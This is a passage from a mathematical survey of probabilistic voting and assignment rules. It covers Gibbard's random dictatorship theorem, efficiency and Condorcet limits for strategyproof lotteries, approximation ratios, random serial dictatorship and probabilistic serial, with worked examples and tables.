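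Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong (2022), in *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences*, state the theorem with a condition that looks even weaker, non-imposition, which requires only that each option wins for certain on at least one combination of ballots. For a strategyproof rule, this implies unanimity. If x wins for certain on some combination of ballots, it still does after the voters move it to the top one by one, because lifting an option never lowers its probability. Rearranging the options below x then doesn't change x's probability, because the rule is localized, so x wins for certain whenever every voter ranks it first.

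Anonymity requires that swapping two voters' ballots never changes the lottery. All voters must therefore have the same chance of being drawn, which is 1/n with n voters, so the uniform random dictatorship is the only anonymous random dictatorship. Lederer describes it as the most decisive rule that is both fair and strategyproof, but adds that its outcome depends on chance as soon as two voters disagree about their favorite.

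### What the rule does well

Under the uniform rule, an option's probability of winning equals the share of voters who rank it first. A minority that never wins a majority vote therefore still gets its first choice with probability proportional to its size. The drawback is that, with n voters, an option that only one voter ranks first wins with probability 1/n even if all the others rank it last.

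Turning up to vote always pays. When one more voter joins n others, the new lottery is

n/(n + 1) · (old lottery) + 1/(n + 1) · (the new voter's favorite for certain)

If a sixth voter who ranks b first joins the five-voter election, the probability of b rises from 2/5 to 1/2, while a falls from 2/5 to 1/3 and c from 1/5 to 1/6. Joining always gives a voter a lottery that strictly dominates the old one, unless their favorite was already certain to win. This property is called strict participation, and many rules lack it. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with enough options and voters, any deterministic rule that always elects the Condorcet winner will sometimes leave a voter worse off for having voted.

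The rule is also SD-efficient when voters submit strict rankings. Brandl and colleagues point out that any lottery is SD-efficient if every possible winner is some voter's unique first choice. As with the coin flip between a and b, a lottery that dominated it for everyone would have to give each possible winner at least as much probability. Since those probabilities already sum to one, it would be the same lottery.

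### A compromise that everyone prefers

Suppose the four voters in the example who rank a or b first have utility 1 for their favorite, 0.8 for c and 0 for their last choice. The fifth voter has utility 1 for c, 0.5 for a and 0 for b.

| Voters | Expected utility under random dictatorship | Utility if c wins for certain |
|---|---|---|
| The two who rank a first | 2/5 · 1 + 1/5 · 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.8 |
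| The two who rank b first | 2/5 · 1 + 1/5 · 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.8 |
| The one who ranks c first | 1/5 · 1 + 2/5 · 0.5 = 0.4 | 1 |

All five voters would rather have c for certain, so random dictatorship is not ex ante efficient here. Its lottery is still SD-efficient, because c for certain does not dominate it. Electing c cuts the chance of a from 2/5 to 0, which would be a loss for a voter who ranks a first and is nearly indifferent among the other alternatives.

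If the first four voters valued c at only 0.3, random dictatorship would give each of them 0.46, and no other lottery would be better for all five.

Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005), in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, give an example with 1,000 voters and 1,001 options. Each voter has a different favorite, and all of them rank the remaining option second. Random dictatorship picks each favorite with probability 1/1000 and never picks the shared second choice. This lottery is SD-efficient, but if voters value their favorite at 1, the second choice at 0.9 and everything else at almost nothing, its expected value to each voter is only about 0.001.

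### Only a fixed dictator guarantees ex ante efficiency

By Gibbard's second corollary, a strategyproof rule for three or more options can be ex ante efficient only if it is a dictatorship, in which the same voter decides every time. Adjusting the probabilities in a random dictatorship therefore cannot make it ex ante efficient unless one voter is always drawn.

An ex ante efficient rule is also ex post efficient, so by the first corollary the rule is a random dictatorship. Suppose it draws Kim with probability α strictly between 0 and 1. Gibbard constructs an election with two camps, Kim and everyone else, and a compromise y between them.

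| Option | Kim's utility | Everyone else's utility |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 |
| y | between α and 1 | between 1 − α and 1 |
| z | 0 | 1 |
| any other | below 0 | below 0 |

The draw elects x with probability α and z with probability 1 − α. This gives Kim an expected utility of α and each of the others 1 − α. Everyone would be better off with y for certain, so the rule is not ex ante efficient. The rule avoids this inefficiency only if one voter is drawn with probability 1.

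A fixed dictatorship passes the test because no lottery is better for the dictator than getting their favorite for certain, but it ignores the other voters. If one of the voters who rank a first were dictator in the five-voter election, a would win every time, and the two voters who rank b first would always get their last choice. Gibbard extends the corollary to ballots with ties.

The proof needs only one bad election, and the loss in Gibbard's election can be tiny. If α is 1/1000, everyone except Kim must value y above 0.999, and each of them gains less than 0.001 from switching to y. If α is 1/2, both camps can gain almost 1/2. The loss is greatest when power is evenly spread and people agree on a second choice that they like nearly as much as their first, as the 1,000 voters do.

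### Do ballots that record intensity help?

In the five-voter election, the rule misses the compromise because the ballots don't show whether c is worth 0.8 or 0.3 to the voters. Asking voters for these values doesn't help if the rule doesn't use chance. If two utility scales with the same ranking led to different winners, a voter would always report the scale that elected the winner they preferred. *Ordinality in Random Allocation* (2025) notes that it is less clear whether asking is pointless for lotteries, since two voters with the same ranking can prefer different lotteries and so have no reason to imitate each other.

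Hylland proved in 1980 that even when voters report utilities, a strategyproof and unanimous rule must be a random dictatorship. He never published the paper, and Dutta and colleagues give a simpler proof. Gibbard's method does not work for these ballots, because changing the reported utility of one option could in principle change the probabilities of all the others.

The proof begins with two voters, Ann and Bob, and relies on voters who like their second choice almost as much as their first. Suppose Ann's favorite is a, and Bob's favorite is b, with a only slightly behind. If Bob named a as his favorite, a would win for certain by unanimity. For an honest ballot to serve him at least as well, the resulting lottery must put nearly all its probability on a and b. The proof then shows that, as Bob's values for a and b approach each other, a's probability approaches a number λ that is the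 same for every pair of favorites and does not depend on the rest of Ann's ballot. The same split holds if Ann is almost indifferent instead.

We still have to rule out options other than the two voters' favorites. Suppose Ann's favorite is a and Bob's is b, but some third option s has positive probability. Raising an option's reported utility never lowers its probability, so s still has positive probability when both voters value it at almost 1. Call the resulting probabilities p(a), p(b) and p(s).

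1. Imagine that Ann's true favorite is s, with every other option close behind except b, which she values at 0. If she votes honestly, s wins with probability λ and b with 1 − λ. If she instead pretends that a is her favorite and s a close second, she avoids b with probability 1 − p(b). Honesty is safe only if λ ≥ 1 − p(b).
2. The same reasoning for Bob, with a as the option to avoid, gives 1 − λ ≥ 1 − p(a).
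3. Adding the two inequalities gives p(a) + p(b) ≥ 1, so nothing is left for s.

The result for more than two voters follows by treating two of them as one and repeating the argument.

Real people may not notice arbitrarily small differences in value, so Dutta and colleagues also consider utilities that come in steps of size η. This makes a small amount of compromise possible, as in their rule for two voters and three options. If the voters have opposite rankings and both value the middle option at 1/2 or more, that option wins with a small probability and the two favorites split the remaining probability equally. Otherwise the rule behaves like a random dictatorship in which each voter has an equal chance of being drawn.

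The middle option's probability can be at most η/(1 + η), which is 1/5 for steps of 1/4 and 1/9 for steps of 1/8. If it were higher, a voter whose favorite is the other voter's second choice could gain by pretending to rank it second too, so that the rule treats it as the compromise. The lie also moves some probability to an option that the voter values at least η less than their favorite, and this loss must outweigh the gain to keep the voter honest.

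The room for compromise disappears as the steps shrink, because wherever a sequence of unanimous, strategyproof rules on finer and finer scales converges, it converges to a random dictatorship. Near-indifference has a similar effect on rules that use only rankings. Lederer requires only that voters with certain utilities can't gain by lying. If those voters include some who see almost no difference between their top two options, an ex post efficient rule can guarantee an option a chance of winning hardly higher than its share of first choices.

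### Rules that do use intensity

Dropping the unanimity requirement allows more strategyproof rules. In *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms*, Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2016) give an example with a voter who ranks *a*, *b*, *c*. If the utility gap between *a* and *b* is larger than the gap between *b* and *c*, the voter gets 1/4 *a* + 1/4 *b* + 1/2 *c*. If it is smaller, the voter gets 3/4 *b* + 1/4 *c*. The voter's expected utility from the first lottery minus that from the second is a quarter of the first gap minus the second, so the rule always assigns the lottery the voter prefers and is therefore strategyproof. It violates unanimity because even a lone voter never gets *a* for certain.

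This rule jumps from one lottery to the other when the gaps are equal. Ehlers and colleagues prove that such jumps are essential in their setting, where voters may report utilities on any positive scale. If a strategyproof rule's lottery changes continuously with a voter's intensities while the ranking stays the same, multiplying all the voter's utilities by the same factor cannot change the lottery. Under a stronger condition, uniform continuity, the rule must ignore intensity. Shrinking two sets of utilities with the same ranking towards zero brings them arbitrarily close without changing their lotteries, so uniform continuity requires those lotteries to be equal. How strongly this result counts against using intensity depends on whether there is good reason to demand uniform continuity, which *Ordinality in Random Allocation* (2025) calls a strong property.

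Using reported intensities can also improve the result for voters as a group. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, measure a rule by the share of the maximum total utility it achieves in the worst case, with each voter's utilities running from 0 to 1. With three options and many voters, random dictatorship guarantees about half, and no strategyproof rule based on rankings guarantees more than 0.641. A rule that draws one voter and uses that voter's reported intensities guarantees more than 0.660. It mixes random dictatorship with a lottery whose probabilities, like those in Zeckhauser's scheme, depend on the square of the value reported for the middle option.

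Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen called the characterization of strategyproof rules for voters who report utilities "still an open problem". Gibbard's 1978 follow-up paper covers only procedures that give each voter finitely many possible messages, which excludes ballots that ask for an exact utility. There are counterexamples to the natural guess that strategyproof rules for these voters are again mixtures of unilateral and duple rules. In *Strategy-proof probabilistic rules for expected utility maximizers*, van der Stel, Bogomolnaia and Barberà present a large class of such strategyproof rules.

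Relaxing the demand for honesty does not restore full efficiency either. *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (2023) shows that dictatorship is still the only efficient possibility when honest voting only has to be best on average, given a voter's beliefs about the others and assuming that they vote honestly. Efficiency there amounts to maximizing a weighted sum of the voters' utilities. A rule that does this works like a vote by scores, which gives voters an incentive to exaggerate. Someone who slightly prefers a to c, for example, can help a by giving c a score of zero.

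### Drawing two voters to make a shortlist

A committee may vote on a shortlist and leave the final choice for later. For this setting, *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* studies "random bi-dictatorial" rules. Such a rule draws a pair of voters, possibly the same voter twice, according to fixed probabilities and shortlists their favorites.

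In the paper's example with three voters, the rule draws voter 1 alone with probability 0.2, voters 1 and 2 together with 0.2, voter 2 alone with 0.1, voters 2 and 3 together with 0.4, and voter 3 alone with 0.1. If voters 1 and 2 favor *a* and voter 3 favors *b*, the shortlist contains only *a* with probability 0.5, only *b* with 0.1, and both with 0.4.

These rules are strategyproof if voters regard every option on a shortlist as equally likely to win. If voters can hold other beliefs, only random dictatorships are strategyproof. For example, suppose a voter values a at 1, c at 0.9 and b at 0, and the other voter drawn favors b. With equal chances, a shortlist of a and b is worth 0.5 and a shortlist of c and b is worth 0.45, so the voter should name a, their true favorite. But if the voter thinks b is three times as likely as a to win from the first shortlist, and c is twice as likely as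 b to win from the second, the shortlists are worth 0.25 and 0.6, and the voter gains by naming c.

Where the rules work, they add little to an ordinary random dictatorship. If a fair draw settles the final choice in the three-voter example, a wins with probability 0.7 and b with 0.3, as if the rule had drawn one voter, with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. An option that everyone ranks second still never reaches the shortlist.

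## How much majority support and efficiency a strategyproof rule can deliver

Random dictatorship elects only first choices, so it can pass over a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every rival head-to-head. No strategyproof rule always elects the Condorcet winner when one exists. Brandt and colleagues prove this with three voters in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*.

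Take one voter of each type from the five-voter election, with the rankings a, c, b; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Option c beats each rival 2 to 1, so the rule must elect c for certain. If the first voter submits a, b, c instead, the majorities form a cycle, and the rule must give at least one of the three options a positive probability. If that option is a, the lie has raised the chance of the first voter's favorite from zero, so the honest lottery does not dominate the dishonest one, and the rule is not strategyproof.

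Options b and c lead to the same problem. Suppose b has a positive probability in the cycle, where the second voter submits b, c, a. If this voter's true ranking is b, a, c, an honest ballot would make a the Condorcet winner, but the lie gives the voter a chance of getting b. If c has a positive probability, the third voter can gain by lying in the same way when their true ranking is c, b, a. Adding back the other two voters from the five-voter election changes nothing, because their rankings are opposites and cancel out in every majority vote.

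In their paper on super Condorcet domains, Brandt and colleagues assume that the number of voters is odd and that the ballots, honest or not, always produce a Condorcet winner. Electing that winner is then strategyproof. But adding even one election with a cycle can leave random dictatorships as the only strategyproof rules under which every option can win for certain. Voters who may rank the options however they like can always produce a cycle, so the practical question is how large a chance of winning a strategyproof rule can guarantee a Condorcet winner.

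### At most 2/m for a Condorcet winner

With m options and at least three voters, no strategyproof rule can guarantee a Condorcet winner a probability above 2/m. Brandt and colleagues begin the proof by averaging a rule over all ways of renaming voters and options, which makes it anonymous and neutral without lowering its guarantee. By Barberà's theorem, the averaged rule is a mixture of a point voting rule, which scores options by their places on the ballots, and a supporting size rule, which scores them by their head-to-head votes.

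With m options, a supporting size rule can give an option a probability of at most 2/m, even if that option wins every pairwise vote unanimously. This is because the rule splits a probability of 2/(m(m − 1)) between the two options in each pair, and each option belongs to m − 1 pairs.

Point voting rules fall short because they base an option's probability only on its places on the ballots, which don't determine whether it is the Condorcet winner. Suppose two voters rank x, y, z and a third ranks y, z, x. Option x is the Condorcet winner. If one of the first two voters changed their ballot to z, y, x, the Condorcet winner would be y. Since y has the same place on every ballot in both elections, a point voting rule gives it the same probability in both. Any probability the rule guarantees to a Condorcet winner must therefore go to both x and y in the first election, so the guarantee can't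 exceed 1/2, which is less than 2/3. For larger m, Brandt and colleagues construct elections in which at least half of the options are in the same situation as x or y, and they show that a point voting rule's guarantee is always below 2/m.

The Copeland-proportional lottery, or random-pair rule, is the only anonymous and neutral strategyproof rule that reaches the limit. Such a rule must be a pure supporting size rule, because any weight on a point voting rule would lower the guarantee. It must also give each pair's whole share of the probability to the majority winner, however narrow the majority, because a Condorcet winner may win every pairwise vote by the smallest possible margin.

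Rules that treat options unequally can match this guarantee but not beat it. One such rule arranges the options in a circle, picks two neighbors at random and holds a majority vote between them. Each option belongs to two of the m neighboring pairs, so a Condorcet winner again wins with probability 2/m. The limit doesn't apply with two voters, because a Condorcet winner must be both voters' first choice and random dictatorship always elects it.

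In the five-voter election, the 2/3 probability that c gets under the random-pair rule is therefore the most that any strategyproof rule can guarantee with three options. Random dictatorship gives c 1/5, less than the 1/3 it would get if the group picked an option uniformly at random. The Borda-proportional lottery gives c 2/5. With m options and an odd number n of voters, this lottery guarantees 1/m + 1/(mn), so its advantage over a uniform pick shrinks toward zero as the electorate grows.

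These figures describe the worst case, and the two main rules behave differently in other elections. With m options, the random-pair rule always elects a Condorcet winner, if there is one, with probability 2/m. Random dictatorship elects it with probability equal to its share of first choices, which can be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Random dictatorship is therefore more likely to elect a Condorcet winner when more than a fraction 2/m of the voters rank it first. This threshold is 20% with ten options and 2% with 100.

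### Letting rejected options have a small chance

An option is dominated if every voter ranks it below the same other option. Random dictatorships are the only strategyproof rules that never elect a dominated option, but a group might accept a rule that elects one extremely rarely. Brandt and colleagues consider a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which nobody could distinguish from zero in practice. If allowing such a small probability made much better rules possible, Gibbard's result would matter little in practice.

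A strategyproof rule that rarely picks dominated options must be close to a random dictatorship. Suppose there are m ≥ 3 options and a strategyproof rule never gives a dominated option a probability of more than (1 − ε)/m, for some ε between 0 and 1. The rule must then use a random dictatorship with probability at least ε and another strategyproof rule the rest of the time. Setting ε = 1 gives Gibbard's original theorem. With ten options and a limit of 1% for each dominated option, the random dictatorship has a weight of at least 90%. With a limit of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the other rule has a weight of at most 10⁻⁹⁹.

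The weight of the random dictatorship inside a rule is the sum, over all voters, of the smallest amount of probability that ever moves when that voter swaps their top two options. Under the random-pair rule the weight is zero, because a single voter's swap often leaves the majority winner unchanged. Under the Borda-proportional lottery with three options and five voters, every such swap moves a probability of 1/15, so the weight is 1/3.

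The main step in the proof is to show that a strategyproof rule with no random dictatorship inside it gives some dominated option at least 1/m in some election. For anonymous and neutral rules, an election in which everyone ranks x first and y second is enough:

- **The point voting part.** Swapping a voter's top two options must sometimes move nothing, so first and second place have the same score. This is the highest score on the ballot, so it is at least the average, and y gets at least 1/m.
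- **The supporting size part.** Option y loses only to x and wins its other m − 2 votes unanimously. A unanimous winner gets at least half of its pair's share, and whatever it gets beyond half is taken from the loser. Writing b for the winner's part, y collects (m − 2)b + 2/(m(m − 1)) − b. This is smallest when b is half of the share, 1/(m(m − 1)), and then it equals 1/m.

Rules that favor some voters or options need a longer proof, because averaging rules that contain no random dictatorship can produce one that does.

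The theorem follows from splitting the rule into a random dictatorship with the largest possible weight γ and a remainder with weight 1 − γ. The remainder contains no random dictatorship, so in some election it gives a dominated option a probability of at least 1/m. The whole rule therefore gives that option at least (1 − γ)/m. If the limit on this probability is (1 − ε)/m, γ must be at least ε.

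By this measure, any strategyproof rule with no random dictatorship component does no better than a uniform lottery, which ignores the ballots and picks each of the m options with probability 1/m. With four or more options, the only anonymous rules that meet the bound exactly are mixtures of uniform random dictatorship and the uniform lottery. Nobody would adopt such a mixture for its own sake, since the uniform lottery only adds noise.

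Limiting the probability of each dominated option can also leave their total probability high. If all voters submit the same ranking of ten options, the random-pair rule gives their shared favorite 20% and the dominated options the other 80%. Brandt and colleagues note that anonymous and neutral strategyproof rules that contain no random dictatorship can give dominated options at least half of the probability in total. This claim fails with three options, where the random-pair rule gives them at most 1/3, but it holds with four or more.

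### Majority support against efficiency

The two goals also conflict directly. Let α be the probability that a strategyproof rule guarantees to a Condorcet winner, and β the highest probability that it ever gives a dominated option. With at least four options and five voters, Brandt and colleagues prove that

β ≥ α · (m − 2)/(m − 1)

The proof compares two elections under the averaged rule. In the first, everyone ranks x first and y second, so y is dominated. In the second, nobody ranks the Condorcet winner w first, and w wins each head-to-head vote by the narrowest possible margin. The second election can have just three voters and four options, with each voter ranking a different rival first and w second.

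Neither y nor w is ever ranked above second, and y is second on every ballot, so y gets at least as much as w from the point voting part. In the supporting size part, w wins m − 1 votes and y wins only m − 2, but y's wins are unanimous, and each counts for at least as much as any of w's. The dominated option y therefore gets at least (m − 2)/(m − 1) of what w gets.

The proof needs a fourth option because, with only three, at least one voter always ranks the Condorcet winner first. If nobody did, every voter would rank at least one of the other two options above it, so at least one of those options would tie with it or beat it.

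| | m = 4 | m = 10 | m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible guarantee for a Condorcet winner, 2/m | 50% | 20% | 2% |
| Highest probability of a dominated option under the random-pair rule, 2(m − 2)/(m(m − 1)) | 33.3% | 17.8% | 1.98% |
| Probability of every option when drawing from a hat, 1/m | 25% | 10% | 1% |
| Smallest possible ratio of β to α, (m − 2)/(m − 1) | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Smallest weight of random dictatorship if no dominated option may get more than 0.1% | 99.6% | 99% | 90% |

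With 100 options, a strategyproof rule can guarantee a Condorcet winner at most a 2% chance, and a rule that achieves this maximum must sometimes give almost the same chance to an option that everyone ranks below another. These limits hold for any number of voters. The random-pair rule is worth serious consideration for three or four options, but with a long list the ballots have almost no effect on the outcome.

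Mixtures of uniform random dictatorship and the random-pair rule are the only anonymous and neutral strategyproof rules that achieve the smallest possible β for their α. This favors Gibbard's coin flip between the two, though its worst-case numbers are modest. With ten options, the coin flip guarantees a Condorcet winner at least a 10% chance, the same as drawing an option from a hat, and gives a dominated option at most 8.9%. Its main advantage over the hat is that a unanimous favorite wins with probability 60% rather than 10%.

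### How closely a lottery can follow ordinary scores

Electing the best option only rarely would matter less if the other possible winners were nearly as good. Procaccia measures this by comparing the expected score of a strategyproof lottery's winner with the highest score of any option in the same election. The ratio of the two depends on whether the scores are Borda, Copeland or plurality (the number of first choices).

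The natural lotteries elect each option with probability proportional to its score. For plurality this is random dictatorship. Suppose the top option has a share t of all the points. The lottery elects it with probability t, and in the worst case the other m − 1 options split the remaining points evenly. The ratio is then

t + (1 − t)²/((m − 1)t)

For plurality, t can take nearly any value, and the ratio is lowest at t = 1/√m, where it equals 2/(1 + √m). Under Borda and Copeland scoring, no option can receive more than 2/m of the points. With four or more options, the ratio is lowest at that limit, where it equals m/(2(m − 1)).

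| Guaranteed share of the highest score | m = 4 | m = 10 | m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, random dictatorship | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Plurality, drawing from a hat | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Borda, Borda-proportional lottery | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.505 |
| Copeland, random-pair rule | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.505 |
| Borda or Copeland, drawing from a hat | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The Borda and Copeland figures are higher than those for plurality, but they improve less on drawing an option from a hat, which already achieves 0.5 because the average option has half of the maximum possible score. In the five-voter election, where the Borda scores are 5, 4 and 6, the Borda-proportional lottery achieves 86% of the top score and the hat achieves 83%. Random dictatorship's plurality ratio falls as the number of options grows, but with 100 options it is 18 times the hat's.

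Other strategyproof rules can't do much better. For plurality, Procaccia uses Gibbard's decomposition to construct a bad election for any given rule. With 100 voters and 100 options, there are ten voters who have little weight in the rule's unilateral parts and ten options that seldom appear in its duple parts. In the bad election, those ten voters all rank the same one of those ten options first, and the other 90 voters each have a different favorite among the remaining 90 options. The shared favorite has ten first choices and every other option has at most one, but the rule elects the shared favorite with probability at most 20%. The winner's expected plurality score is therefore at most 3, so its ratio to the highest score is at most 0.3. In general, with m options, the limit is 3/√m, which shrinks at the same rate as random dictatorship's guarantee.

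Procaccia places one good option somewhere in the top √m positions of every ballot and rotates the others so that their Borda scores are roughly average. A rule that uses only one ballot can't distinguish the good option from the others in the top √m, and a rule restricted to two options usually leaves it out. The best achievable ratio therefore approaches 1/2 as m grows. A similar construction gives the same limit for Copeland.

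The results are worse for the maximin score, which is the number of voters who support an option in its weakest head-to-head vote. No strategyproof rule can guarantee more than about 6/m of the highest maximin score, because that score can depend on one particular pair, which a random draw usually won't select.

A high ratio doesn't always mean a good choice, either. If an option's score is the number of ballots that do not rank it last, a strategyproof lottery comes close to the maximum score as m grows. Procaccia suspects that this result reflects how the score is counted, and leaves open whether a strategyproof lottery can do well at keeping the number of last places low.

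Procaccia asks in a paper's title whether approximation can circumvent the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, and concedes that the paper's results hardly support a positive answer. This is largely due to the strict definition of strategyproofness, since Brandt and Lederer show that weakly strategyproof lotteries can approximate the plurality and Copeland rules as closely as desired.

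## Random serial dictatorship: what changes when voters are indifferent

Gibbard's theorem assumes that no voter ranks two options as equal. But voters are often indifferent. A student waiting for a dorm room, for example, may not care which rooms the other students get. Gibbard shows with a simple example that the theorem fails once ballots may contain ties.

In the example, one fixed voter, the "dictator", always gets their first choice. If the dictator ranks several options equal first, a second fixed voter, the "prime henchman", gets their favorite among those options, and a predetermined list settles any remaining ties. This rule is a serial dictatorship, and nobody can gain by lying under it, because the dictator already gets a first choice, the henchman already gets the best of what the dictator leaves, and the other voters have no influence.

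With three or more options, the rule is not a mixture of unilateral and duple rules. A duple part would always give some probability to one fixed pair of options, but both have probability zero when the dictator's only first choice is a third option. A unilateral part that used another voter's ballot would ignore the dictator, so it would sometimes elect an option that the dictator does not rank first. Every part would therefore have to use the dictator's ballot alone, but the rule also depends on the henchman's ballot whenever the dictator ranks options equal first.

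The theorem still restricts rules that allow ties on ballots. When no ballot contains a tie, any such rule that is strategyproof must agree with some mixture of unilateral and duple rules. Gibbard thought this was enough reason to reject these rules too, since they would decide a large class of elections badly. His argument is weak where ballots without ties never occur, as when a group assigns objects to its members.

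### Drawing an order of voters

Random serial dictatorship replaces the fixed dictator and henchman with a random order:

1. Draw an order of the voters, with all orders equally likely.
2. Start with all the options. Each voter in turn keeps only their favorites among the options still left.
3. If several options remain at the end, every voter is indifferent among them, so pick one at random.

If the ballots contain no ties, the first voter leaves only one option, and the rule is the same as uniform random dictatorship.

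Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong run the rule on a four-voter election in which two voters have ties, shown here in braces.

| Voter | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 1 | {a, c}, b, d |
| 2 | {b, d}, a, c |
| 3 | a, d, b, c |
| 4 | b, c, a, d |

Each voter comes first with probability 1/4. If voter 3 comes first, a wins, and if voter 4 comes first, b wins. If voter 1 comes first, a and c remain and the next voter decides between them. Voters 2 and 3 would choose a, and voter 4 would choose c. If voter 2 comes first, b and d remain. Voters 1 and 4 would choose b, and voter 3 would choose d. So a wins with probability 1/4 + 1/4 · 2/3 = 5/12 and c wins with probability 1/4 · 1/3 = 1/12. By the same calculation, b wins with probability 5/12 and d with probability 1/12.

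The rule is strategyproof. In any given order, the options left at a voter's turn depend only on the earlier voters' ballots. An honest ballot narrows these options to the voter's favorites among them, so one of those favorites wins whatever the later voters do. A false ballot can't produce a better winner, because the winner still comes from the same options. Honesty is therefore at least as good in every order. Since the order is drawn independently of the ballots, the honest lottery dominates any other the voter could obtain.

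The rule is also ex post efficient. When voters can be indifferent, this means that an option y has probability zero if some option x is at least as good for every voter and better for at least one. Any voter who keeps y also keeps x, so x remains as long as y does. A voter who prefers x to y therefore removes y on their turn, if it is still left.

However, the lottery in the example is not SD-efficient, because all four voters would be better off with 1/2 a + 1/2 b. For voter 3, the chance of a rises from 5/12 to 1/2, the chance of a or d stays at 1/2, and the chance of the last choice, c, falls from 1/12 to zero. Random dictatorship would have produced this lottery if voters 1 and 2 had broken their ties in favor of a and b. Instead, voter 1 leaves the choice between a and c to the next voter, who may be voter 4, the only one who prefers c to a.

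### Assigning objects to people

Random serial dictatorship is best known as a way to assign objects to people. *The Computational Complexity of Random Serial Dictatorship* (Aziz, Brandt and Brill, 2013) describes this as a special case of voting in which each option is a complete assignment. With four people and four objects there are 24 options, and someone who cares only about their own object is indifferent among the six that give them the same one. Even if they rank the objects strictly, their ballot therefore contains four groups of six tied options.

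In this setting, the organizer draws a random order of people, and each person in turn takes their favorite remaining object. *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness* (Ben Zaquen and Holzman, 2026) lists school places, dorm rooms and public housing as typical uses, since payments are often unavailable or unwanted there.

Gibbard's theorem singles out random dictatorship when ballots have no ties, and economists long wondered whether something similar holds for assignment. The natural conditions are ex post efficiency, strategyproofness and equal treatment of equals, which requires that two people with the same ranking get the same chances. Ben Zaquen and Holzman show that these conditions guarantee each person the same chances as under random serial dictatorship only if there are at most three people, with any number of objects, or exactly four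 people and four objects. Basteck and Ehlers had already constructed other rules for five or more people and objects. Some of the alternatives also satisfy several further conditions, so uniqueness under these conditions can't justify choosing random serial dictatorship in large problems.

### A lottery that all four people prefer

*A new solution to the random assignment problem* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2001) gives the best-known example of the rule's inefficiency. Persons 1 and 2 rank four objects in the order a, b, c, d, and persons 3 and 4 rank them in the order b, a, d, c.

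In every order, the first two people take a and b, and the last two take c and d. Person 1's chances are as follows.

- **First in the order (1/4):** person 1 takes a.
- **Second (1/4):** person 1 gets b if person 2 went first, which has probability 1/3, and a otherwise.
- **Third (1/4):** person 1 takes c.
- **Fourth (1/4):** person 1 gets d if person 2 went third, which has probability 1/3, and c otherwise.

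Suppose the group instead flips one coin to decide which of persons 1 and 2 gets a and which gets c, and another to divide b and d between persons 3 and 4.

| Person 1's chances | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 |
| Coin flips | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

The coin flips move a probability of 1/12 from person 1's second choice to their first, and another 1/12 from their fourth to their third. The other three people gain in the same way, whatever their utilities.

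The people can't make this improvement by trading after the draw. Person 1 gets b only when person 2 has already taken a, and person 2 doesn't want to swap. Likewise, person 3 gets a only when person 4 has b. But before the draw, persons 1 and 3 would both gain if person 1 gave person 3 a 1/12 chance of b in return for a 1/12 chance of a. The lottery is therefore inefficient even though every assignment it can produce is efficient. When there is one object of each type, the share of possible combinations of rankings for which the rule is SD-efficient shrinks to zero as the problem grows.

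Bogomolnaia and Moulin proposed another rule, probabilistic serial, which treats each object as one unit of probability. Everyone "eats" their favorite remaining object at the same speed, and a person's chance of getting an object is the amount of it they eat. In the example, persons 1 and 2 each eat half of a, and persons 3 and 4 each eat half of b. The two pairs then share c and d, which gives the same result as the coin flips.

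Probabilistic serial is always SD-efficient, but it sometimes rewards lying. Suppose person 1 ranks three objects a, b, c, person 2 ranks them b, a, c, and person 3 ranks them b, c, a. If all three are honest, person 1 eats a alone until the other two finish b, and ends up with 3/4 a + 1/4 c. If person 1 pretends to like b best, all three first share b, and then persons 1 and 2 share a. Person 1 now gets 1/2 a + 1/3 b + 1/6 c. If person 1 values a at 1, b at 0.9 and c at 0, the lie raises their expected utility from 0.75 to 0.8. The lie works because nobody else eats a at first, so person 1 can take a share of b before it runs out and still get to a in time.

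*Strategy-Proof and Minimally Wasteful Random Assignment* (2026) calls the choice between these two rules a much-discussed tradeoff. Probabilistic serial is also envy-free, meaning that each person's chances dominate everyone else's by that person's own ranking. Random serial dictatorship is strategyproof but neither SD-efficient nor envy-free.

Ben Zaquen and Holzman list several ways to strengthen just one of the three conditions of ex post efficiency, equal treatment of equals and strategyproofness so that no rule satisfies all three. Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved this for strengthening ex post efficiency to SD-efficiency, Nesterov for strengthening equal treatment of equals to envy-freeness, and Bade for a form of strategyproofness that also covers lies by groups.

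### Two impossibility theorems for ballots with ties

In voting, the conflict persists even under weak strategyproofness, which forbids only lies that would benefit the voter no matter what their utilities are. Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong prove that, with at least four voters and four options, no anonymous and neutral rule that extends random dictatorship to ballots with ties is both SD-efficient and weakly strategyproof.

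Their proof ends with this election:

| Voter | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 1 | c, {a, b}, d |
| 2 | b, {a, c}, d |
| 3 | a, d, {b, c} |
| 4 | b, c, a, d |

Everyone has a single favorite, so an extension of random dictatorship must return 1/4 a + 1/2 b + 1/4 c. Suppose voter 4 pretends to be indifferent between b and c. Swapping b with c and voter 1 with voter 2 then leaves the ballots unchanged, so b and c must have the same probability. Every voter prefers a to d, so d gets zero. A chain of comparisons with other elections shows that a must also get zero, which leaves 1/2 b + 1/2 c. By lying, voter 4 moves a probability of 1/4 from a, their third choice, to c, their second, without reducing the chance of their first choice. Voter 4 therefore gains under any utilities consistent with their true ranking.

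This theorem leaves open whether a rule quite unlike random dictatorship could do better. Brandl and colleagues proved with a computer's help that, with at least four voters and four options, no anonymous and neutral rule that lets voters rank options as tied is both SD-efficient and weakly strategyproof.

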